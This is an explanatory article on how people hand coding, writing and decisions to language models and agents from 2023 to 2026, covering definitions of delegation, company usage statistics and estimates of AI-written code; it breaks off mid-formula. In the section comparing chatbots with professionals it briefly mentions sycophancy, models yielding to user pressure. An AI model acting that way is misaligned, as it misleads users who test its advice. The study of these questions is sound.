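# Early delegation of knowledge work and decisions to language models, 2023 to 2026

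## What counts as delegating work or a decision to a language model

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Most people know language models as chatbots, which reply to typed questions and leave the person to decide what to do with the answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out several steps of a task on a person's behalf. Since 2023 people and firms have given chatbots and agents a growing share of their coding, writing, customer service, analysis and personal decisions. Researchers do not all define delegation the same way, so how much of this counts as delegation depends on the definition.

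OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its first consumer product, in November 2022, and by July 2026 it counted more than a billion active users across its services (CTV News). In 2023 using a language model mostly meant chatting with one. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and later for other office work, followed in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data by people who work for the company, found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined some 177,000 tools that agents use and found that tools that can change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads in January 2025 to 65% in February 2026. In December 2026 OpenAI was extending an always-on agent called Dots to paying users worldwide (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million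 Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

Far more people still use chat than agents. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, compared with about 35 million for Codex and the office agent ChatGPT Work, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In June, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. Product names are only a rough guide to whether a model is working as an agent. Johnston and colleagues found that ChatGPT used an outside tool in about 20% of its turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it), while Codex used none in about 40%. There is also no agreed definition of an agent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

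The figures matter because of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that many small replacements of human labour and judgement by AI could add up to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. Heavy chatbot use is weak evidence of such a loss. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), whose corresponding author works at Google, found that daily users often connect their use with a stronger sense of personal agency. People can misjudge their own agency, but the finding is reason enough not to assume that people are losing control because more of them use chatbots.

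### A job offer

Consulting a language model means asking it for information or an opinion while still weighing the matter oneself. Suppose an accountant in Leeds is offered a job in Lisbon with better pay but longer hours. She is consulting a chatbot if she asks it about rents in Lisbon and how probation periods work in Portugal. She is still consulting it if she asks whether to take the job, is told to accept, and considers that advice along with her own doubts and her sister's opinion.

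She might also get the same recommendation and check it before accepting, by working out her pay after rent, reading the contract and calling someone who used to work at the firm. Or she might read the recommendation, feel relieved and sign. Only this last case is delegation, which means letting a model's output stand as the work or the decision, with little checking or deliberation of one's own.

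Someone who makes a phone call to check a model's answer before signing off on it can leave the same chat log as someone who signs without checking. This is a problem for much of the evidence on delegation, because the AI companies hold the largest records of what people ask but know little about what people do next. Researchers who work from transcripts have to rely on the wording of the request. The scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for instance, separates users who repeatedly ask what they should do from users who get help thinking a choice through. That is a sensible proxy, but it would overstate how much an accountant delegates if she asks "should I take it?" and then spends a week deliberating.

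An experiment can avoid this difficulty by making the model wrong on purpose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and used hidden instructions to control whether the assistant's answer was correct. In their first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people without the assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who checked the answers properly would not have adopted the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this adoption with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from "verify-then-adopt", which is what the accountant does when she rings the former employee. Their puzzles had none of the stakes of a move to Lisbon, so the result shows that unchecked adoption happens, but not how often it happens in decisions that matter.

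Delegation may lead to replacement or dependence, but neither follows automatically. Replacement happens if the accountant leaves and her old employer has a model do her monthly reconciliations instead of filling her post. Dependence means that stopping would be costly or impossible, as it would be if a year later nobody in the office could close the books without the model. The accountant could also accept one recommendation unchecked and never open a chatbot again. Checking a model's work doesn't rule out dependence, since a translator may check every line it produces and still be unable to meet her deadlines without it.

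### The strict definition

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) gives the most careful definition for decisions. A person delegates to AI when they base a decision that matters on a model's recommendation, interpretation or framing, and do little to verify it independently, hardly compare it with other options, or put less of their own thought into the choice. Asking for background information does not necessarily count as delegation, but acting on the answer may.

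The definition joins its three conditions with "or", so someone who verifies every fact but never considers another option has still delegated. It also covers framing as well as advice. Suppose the chatbot presents the Lisbon offer as a choice between money and free time and recommends accepting it, but the accountant values her evenings and turns the job down. She has rejected the model's advice, but if she never considered what the job would do for her career, she may still have delegated the framing of the decision to the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point about firms, using a distinction from economics between formal and real authority. It argues that a manager may keep the right to sign off on a decision while the system that chooses the options and describes the trade-offs gains much of the actual control.

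Nobody knows how many people delegate in this sense. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno survey work on health, law, finance and emotional support, and acknowledge that most of it examines intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in consequential decisions. They give evaluating a job offer as an example of a task where the model's output substitutes for the user's reasoning "in many cases". That claim goes further than their evidence, which, as they write a paragraph later, cannot establish how widespread such substitution is.

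In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people saw three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. They then chose which advisor, if any, they would consult on a new task, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act for them. The share of choices that went to no advisor rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting, so participants did distinguish between asking an AI for advice and authorising it to act. But the tasks were hypothetical, so the study measured willingness to delegate rather than actual delegation.

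To find where consultation turns into delegation, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose observing what people do when a model's advice conflicts with their earlier view or with an expert's. They would also measure whether people search less, spend less time on the options, seek fewer second opinions, or become less willing to justify the choice in their own words. These are good tests, but they are expensive to run, which partly explains why surveys of use are much more common.

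### Hard cases

The accountant has a chatbot translate her letter to a Lisbon landlord into Portuguese, which she cannot read, so she cannot check the result. She has delegated the translation but no decision, since she chose what the letter would say. Shaw and Nave would class this as cognitive offloading, which means handing a discrete task to a tool, as one does with a calculator. But if the letter accepts a lease, a mistranslated notice period could commit her to terms she never chose, and the unchecked translation then becomes part of the decision.

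*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for tasks above some basic level of complexity, and correcting spelling falls below it. But a language model that corrects spelling can also rewrite for clarity. If it changes "the losses may continue" to "the losses will continue" in an accountant's report, and the accountant accepts all changes with one click, the report contains a financial judgement that no person made.

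An agent that works overnight shows where people disagree about what delegation means. Suppose a user sets an agent to reconcile a year of invoices at six in the evening and opens the result at nine the next morning. For Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, delegation involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where to delegate is to pass one's contractual duties to another party. By either definition, the user delegated at six. Johnston and colleagues likewise write of "delegated production" when users ask Codex to do work and not only to advise. But if delegation means accepting the output without checking it, the answer depends on what the user does at nine. If she tests the totals and traces the odd entries, she has handed over the execution and kept the judgement. Growth in the use of agents therefore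 measures how many tasks people hand over, but not how many results they check.

The value of a morning check depends mainly on two properties of the task that Tomašev and colleagues identify, verifiability and reversibility. Verifiability is how easily someone can find out whether the result is right. Software can test code or a formal proof automatically, while open-ended research needs slow and expensive human oversight. Reversibility is whether the result can be undone. If the agent only drafted emails to suppliers, she can delete them at nine. If it sent them at two in the morning, they took effect before she saw them. *Overlaying Governance* describes ways to narrow such a grant of authority, by having it expire at a set time, hold only under stated conditions, or require several people's approval.

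A person can oversee a language model without approving each step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. This kind of oversight works only while somebody is watching, so it is absent when an agent works overnight and its user is asleep.

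When a doctor tells her to take a course of tablets, she takes them without verifying the advice, comparing it with anything else or deliberating much. Judged by her conduct alone, she has delegated as completely as when she signed the Lisbon contract on a chatbot's recommendation. Any difference between the two cases must lie in the circumstances surrounding the advice.

### Doctors, lawyers and chatbots

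Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno identify three differences between delegating to a human professional and delegating to a language model. Delegation to a professional is partial, people can contest it, and the professional is accountable. Delegation to a language model, they write, may become total, because the system gives one answer instead of a range of considered options; largely uncontestable, because its reasoning is opaque; and unaccountable, because there is no professional responsibility, liability or recourse. If an employment lawyer misreads the Lisbon contract, the accountant can demand an explanation, complain to a professional body or sue, but if a chatbot misreads it, she has only a transcript of the conversation.

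*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as "agentic tools", which pursue goals with some autonomy but without human-like intentions or moral responsibility, so any responsibility has to rest with people. Yet users tend to treat a fluent chatbot like a friend or a trusted expert. Trust in a doctor rests partly on licensing and liability, and users can extend that trust to a chatbot even though it has no comparable safeguards.

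The contrast is too flattering to humans in some respects, including contestability. A chatbot will explain its advice again at midnight or argue the opposite case on request, which few doctors have time to do. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or expertise so steep that the junior person keeps quiet. They note that medical researchers have linked a significant share of errors to the way senior practitioners supervise. Patients probably keep quiet too. The chatbot's advantage is reduced by sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, because challenging advice does little to test it if the adviser gives way under any pressure.

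Human experts can also be opaque to the people they serve and have interests of their own, so they may withhold information or put other aims first. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the example of government agencies, which know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and which may drift from their original goals. Administrative law addresses this with rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures the agency must follow. People had to create this accountability even for human delegates, and lawmakers could create some of it for language models.

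How much recourse a person loses by consulting a chatbot also depends on where they would otherwise have gone for advice. Many of the conversations that chatbots replace were never with professionals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list the trusted friend and the person's own conscience among the sources that people once consulted, and neither offers recourse for bad advice. They also grant that AI advice can reach people who cannot afford a lawyer or find a doctor. For those people, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, so the missing recourse is a smaller loss.

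Recourse is still the firmest difference between relying on a professional and relying on a model, and scale is another. A careless lawyer misleads her own clients, while a flaw in a popular model can reach everyone who asks a similar question, so that many people make the same mistake at once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that whether this happens depends on how alike the models' answers are and how closely people follow the advice. A survey of who uses chatbots doesn't measure either of these.

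## How much of a task users hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic have both sorted samples of their users' conversations by how much of a task the user hands to the model. Their figures show how much work people give to models, but not how much of the result people accept unchecked.

### How the companies sort conversations

To classify conversations, the companies' researchers have a language model read each sampled one and answer set questions about it. They work with the totals and don't read the conversations themselves. In their study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues had a model sort each request by the result the user wanted, whatever tools Codex used. A request for a sales report would count as a document even if Codex wrote code to draw the charts. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar method, in which Anthropic's model, Claude, answers questions about anonymised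 transcripts. This protects users' privacy, but outsiders cannot check the labels against the conversations.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) divides chat prompts into asking, doing and expressing. Users who are asking want information or advice, those who are doing want the model to produce something, and those who are expressing share a thought or feeling without wanting either. The accountant with the Lisbon offer is asking when she types "what are rents like there?" and doing when she types "write my resignation letter". Asking corresponds only loosely to consultation, because "Should I take the job?" counts as asking even if she then does whatever the chatbot recommends.

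Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) groups into automation and augmentation. Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over the task but returns with corrections. Augmentation covers learning, in which the user asks for an explanation; validation, in which the user asks for feedback on their own work; and task iteration, in which the user and Claude work on something together. Feedback loops and task iteration can be hard to tell apart, so an email that goes through four rounds of changes could be classed as either automation or augmentation.

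Anthropic also rates, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the result, while building a website scores high because it leaves many choices open. The two measures can therefore give opposite results. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of a directive request, so the accountant's letter to her Portuguese landlord would count as automation with little autonomy, and neither measure reflects the fact that she can't read the translation.

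### Automation and augmentation in Claude chats

Anthropic has tracked these classes since 2025 in its Economic Index reports. The shares below are for Claude.ai, its chat site. A few per cent of conversations fell into neither class.

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive requests (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
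| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In September 2025 Appel and colleagues reported that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, mainly because directive requests had become more common. Better models might explain this, since people have less to correct when the first answer is good. Users may also have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. The increase appeared across many occupations, so a change in the kinds of task people brought to Claude is a less likely explanation.

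By November, augmentation was again more common than automation. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between chats, had encouraged people to work through tasks with Claude. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January.

The short-run swings are hard to trust because they depend on which model classifies the conversations. Anthropic switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, for the September report. When Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with its predecessor, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November, and with the older model augmentation would probably have stayed ahead throughout. Directive requests rose significantly with either model, so their growth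 up to August is the safer finding.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026 because more people asked Claude to explain something or check their work. Users also gave Claude slightly more autonomy than in November. Both can increase together. For example, someone who asks for open-ended comments on an essay is doing her own work but lets Claude decide what is wrong with it.

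The mix of conversations had changed too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Programmers were also moving from the chat site to the coding agent Claude Code. A programmer who used to go back and forth with Claude in chat but now gives Claude Code the whole job no longer appears in the chat figures. The chat figures can therefore show more collaboration even while people hand over more work overall.

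Businesses hand over more of a task than people who chat with Claude do. Many connect their software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so a program can send requests without anyone typing. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of this traffic as automation in 2025, compared with about 50% of chats. Some of the API traffic is customer support for billing problems. Sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and work on automated trading each at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026.

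Over the same three months, however, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply. This may be partly because Claude Code, which now sends much of this traffic, splits a coding job into many small calls, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task. If so, the fall reflects how an agent divides its work more than how much firms hand over.

### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

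In its latest update to the Index, in June 2026, Anthropic found that for 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About a third of the gap arose because people use Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they hand over more of each task when doing the same kinds of work.

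Claude Code's greater autonomy is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's stronger models much more often, but this explains only part of the overall gap in autonomy, and a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used the same class of model.

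Anthropic infers that the product probably affects how much users hand over more than the model does. But people also pick the product that suits the way they want to work. A writer who plans to rework every paragraph will open a chat, and one who wants a complete outline filled in may prefer Claude Code. The comparison therefore cannot show how much more the first writer would hand over if she switched to Claude Code.

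Users don't always do less when the model does more work. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupations that usually involve such tasks. In the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Users seem to have stayed involved in the more valuable work.

Anthropic also surveyed its users, starting in April 2026, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those with the most automated sessions rated AI's current abilities higher than others did, and were also the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. Anthropic could not rule out the simplest explanation, that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more willing to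 delegate to it. People who automated more were no less likely to say they were learning more with AI, but Anthropic notes that people who say this may still be losing skills.

The survey covers committed Claude users, not workers in general. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women. The low share of women matters because women in the sample automated about seven percentage points less than men in similar occupations.

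### Users and tokens in the Codex data

Codex users mostly ask it to carry out tasks such as fixing code, configuring software or drafting documents. In the study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, "asking" made up nearly half of all prompts and was more common than "doing". This is a rough baseline because it covers personal as well as work prompts, and because Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex requests into different categories from those in the ChatGPT study.

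Johnston and colleagues measured how far people had moved from chat to agents by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens generated when OpenAI's own staff used Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for organisations with business accounts and 16.5% for individuals. The shift looks much smaller when measured by users, since only 17.3% of organisational users and under 1% of individuals had used Codex.

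Codex's share of tokens can be correctly measured across all users combined or for the average user, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose nine of a firm's ten engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth generates 50,000 tokens in Codex. Only one engineer in ten uses Codex, but it accounts for 85% of the firm's tokens. In the real data, Codex similarly produced 88.3% of all tokens among engineers with business accounts, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

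The number of users is a better guide than the number of tokens to how many people have changed the way they work. Token counts show where the models' output goes, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. They are also a poor measure of the work's value. Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. An explanation typically takes a fifth of the tokens of the median work conversation, while building an app takes more than three times the median. Someone who asks for an app instead of an explanation therefore uses many times more tokens, although either is a single request.

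Conversations are also an awkward unit, because a request for a recipe and an afternoon of programming can each count as one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI ran training sessions during this period, and it does not limit how much its employees use the models. Johnston and colleagues present these results as a sign of what may happen elsewhere once the obstacles to adoption are small, but acknowledge that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. Most firms cannot give their staff unlimited use of a product they make themselves, and few have as much interest in showing that it works.

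Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every measurement in the study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them, such as the tiny share of individuals who use Codex, don't flatter the company. But OpenAI chooses what to count, and growth rates can make a small group look important. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers were increasing more than three times as fast as developers among Codex users, but they were still only about 20% of the just over 5 million people using it each week.

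### Longer tasks

People who use Codex are giving it longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model read requests from a sample of individual users and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent at least one request for a task estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who sent at least one request for a task of an hour or more nearly doubled over the same period, from 35.4% to 70.2%.

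These are estimates of what people asked for, and they don't show whether Codex finished the job or whether anyone used the result. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Because a single long request puts a user over the threshold, part of the increase could come from people sending more requests each month, though a twelvefold rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Codex users are also a small group. If the sample is typical, a quarter of them is fewer than three in every thousand of OpenAI's active individual users.

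The first request in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person more than an hour. This suggests that users tend to give Codex the broad task at the start and then ask for narrower changes. They are responding to what it produces, but asking for a change doesn't mean they have checked all of it.

Some users run several agents at once. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex had five or more agents working at the same time at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, because the hours of agents running in parallel are added together.

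*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did six-sevenths of the company's work. The ratio does help explain why people had become the bottleneck. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for someone to respond. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

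## How much software code is written by AI

The growing use of Codex and Claude Code shows that programmers are handing more work to agents, but it doesn't show how much new code AI writes. Estimates for 2026 range from under 1% to 90%, because researchers and companies look at different code, count different things and see only part of what AI does. The four main methods are training a classifier to recognise AI-written code, counting the markers that AI tools leave in code records, asking developers, and relying on what companies say about themselves.

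Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has its own repository. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and can then open a pull request, which is a request for the project to accept one or more commits. Other people can review the pull request before merging it into the main code. The project may also publish releases, which are numbered versions for people to use.

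### A classifier for Python code

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US. Python is a widely used programming language, and a function is a block of code that does one job. The researchers ran a classifier to detect AI-written code on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers.

Daniotti and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the classifier in an earlier version of the paper. Their examples of human code were mostly functions from 2018, before capable models existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, so the classifier had to learn how AI code differs in style. On new examples it scored 0.964, which means that when given one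 AI function and one human function at random, it rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

A classifier may miss AI code that a programmer has reworked or that came from a newer model with a different style, and it may flag human code that resembles AI code. The sample is also limited to open-source Python, and most companies keep their code private.

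The larger problem is that the data end in 2024, although the abstract in *Science* presents the 29% as current. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026), the US share rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so the estimate describes a time when programmers mostly accepted autocomplete suggestions or copied code from a chatbot. It is probably far too low for 2026.

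Daniotti and colleagues also estimated that AI had raised developers' output, measured in code contributions per quarter, by 3.6%, a small gain given that AI wrote 29% of the functions. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones produced more. AI can write a large share of someone's code without adding much to their output, for example if it mainly saves them typing. The 3.6% estimate is also less certain than the 29%. In the earlier version, the researchers compared the same developers at different levels of AI use and acknowledged that this design is not ideal for establishing cause and effect.

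### Markers in code records

Unlike autocomplete, coding agents often leave visible traces. A project may contain a file of instructions for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and a commit may name the agent as co-author. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22% to 29% of them had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. By the end of May the estimate was 32% to 38%.

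The same team had put adoption at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Agents are even more common in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that they are already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and built a large proportion of these almost entirely.

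These figures are shares of projects, so they reveal little about how much code AI wrote. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent helped with a handful of its commits or most of them. Reading "38% of projects" as "38% of code" could overstate AI's share of code several times over.

Counting commits with an explicit AI marker is a more direct way to measure how much code AI writes. The most closely watched code is in critical packages, the open-source packages that the most other programs depend on. In the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind these packages, the share of commits with a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the increase came in February and March 2026, when Anthropic released new models and Claude Code's co-author lines became much more common. The share changed little after that.

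Almost all of the growth came from commits in which a person declared an AI tool's help, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92% of the total. Commits authored by an autonomous agent started and ended the year at about 0.4%, after a peak of 1.33%. Use was very uneven. Ten repositories accounted for 41% of the year's marked commits, and four in five active repositories had none.

The measured share depends heavily on the choice of projects. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found markers on less than 1% of about 24,000 commits to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects written in C, an older programming language. By the same definition of a marker, the share in critical packages over those six months was 3.6%.

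Counts of marked commits mostly underestimate AI use. Users can switch the markers off, and code from autocomplete or a chatbot usually carries none. Of the 353 critical repositories that contain instructions for a coding agent, 125 had no marked commit in the year. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, but others probably used one without saying so. RedMonk argues that if its figure is wrong, it is too low. That holds for the number of commits AI had a part in, but the figure could overstate AI's share of the code, because a co-author line marks the whole commit even if a person wrote most of it.

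### What developers and companies report

Surveys can cover private code, which researchers studying GitHub cannot see. DX, which sells tools for measuring software development, asks developers at its client companies each quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote. The average was 22% in the last quarter of 2025 and 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026). The average rose to 51.9% in the second quarter, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

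DX credits the jump to better models, more use of agents, pressure from employers to use AI, and practice. Some of the jump may be an artefact of the survey, because the number of organisations fell from more than 500 to more than 400 and the second-quarter results were preliminary. A near doubling in three months, after a quarter that DX had found disappointing, deserves some caution until another survey finds the same.

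Developers' estimates can also be too low or too high. DX suggests that people may leave out work that agents do on their own, or exaggerate if they think their employer rewards AI use. It therefore treats the 51.9% as the share of coding work that developers hand to AI, rather than the share of code that AI writes. This seems sensible, because most people can recall how often they asked a model to do something, even if few know how many of their lines it wrote.

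Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a Sonar survey in which 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers put the AI share at 42% for 2025. That is nearly twice DX's figure for the end of the same year. Sonar asked about code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", which can include code that a person mostly wrote, while DX leaves out AI code that people rewrote heavily.

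AI companies give the highest figures. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that in October 2024, AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei put it at "70, 80, 90 percent" in September 2025. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude was writing 90% of its own code.

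A figure like 90% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to lines, commits or tasks, and whether it includes autocomplete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell coding tools and choose what to count, and their staff are not typical programmers, so their figures are probably too high to apply to other companies.

Pichai has since lost interest in the measure. Google now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga (2026), *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. That makes sense for a company where AI writes most new code, because managers can't tell from a rise in the share from 75% to 85% whether the software got better or arrived sooner.

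### How 5% and 50% can both be right

In mid-2026, about 5% of commits to critical packages carried an AI marker, while developers at DX's client companies said AI wrote about 50% of their code. An example shows how both figures could be correct.

Suppose volunteers make 1,000 commits to an open-source package. AI writes the code in 200 of them, but only 50 of those carry a marker of AI use. Counting markers would give an AI share of 5%, although the true share is 20%.

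A software company's programmers also make 1,000 commits. The company pays for agents and encourages people to use them, so AI writes the code in 400 of the commits. Those average 60 lines, while the 600 written by humans average 40. AI therefore wrote 24,000 of the 48,000 lines, or 50%.

The 50% figure is ten times the 5% figure. In the example, missing markers account for a factor of 4, the difference between volunteers and company programmers for a factor of 2, and counting lines instead of commits for a factor of 1.25.

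The numbers are only an illustration, but there is evidence for each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used Microsoft's internal records in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and found that traces in public repositories identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous coding agent in November 2025. Rates also differ between groups. The critical packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had a marker rate of 6.8%, one of the highest of any family of packages, but the rate was 0.9% without the repositories of Microsoft and its related projects. The units of code being counted also vary in size. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, an increase of 64%, which DX describes as nearly a doubling.

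Nobody has measured all these factors for the same programmers. The example shows the two figures are compatible, but it can't confirm the 50%, which still depends on what developers remember and are willing to say. AI probably writes around half the code at many companies that have embraced it, and less in most long-established open-source projects. There is no good estimate for the software industry as a whole.

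These figures also don't show how much code people have delegated to AI, in the sense of letting it stand with little checking. Google's 75% is code that engineers approved, whether they studied every line or only glanced at it.

### From lines of code to released software

AI could write half of all code without doubling the amount of software. Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the extra code produced with AI ends up in finished products. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the programmer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

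The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The table shows how much output each kind of tool added, as a percentage of what developers had produced before.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
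| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Accounts of the study give different numbers because some combine the effects of the three tools. Quartz (2026) reported the results for interactive agents alone, which were 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that all three tools together led to 180% more commits and 30% more releases. In both accounts, releases increased far less than coding output.

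The percentages don't show how much total output grew. Demirer and colleagues averaged developers' individual percentage gains, which gives people who write little code as much weight as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

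People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to increase output. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, a similar bias would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents. But 23% is about as large as the gain in releases, so the effect on finished software is much less certain than the effect on code.

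To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with further work, such as checking the code and fitting it together. They chose the values in their model to match the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. If the supply from one stage grows by a factor of A and people do no more work than before, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

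(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

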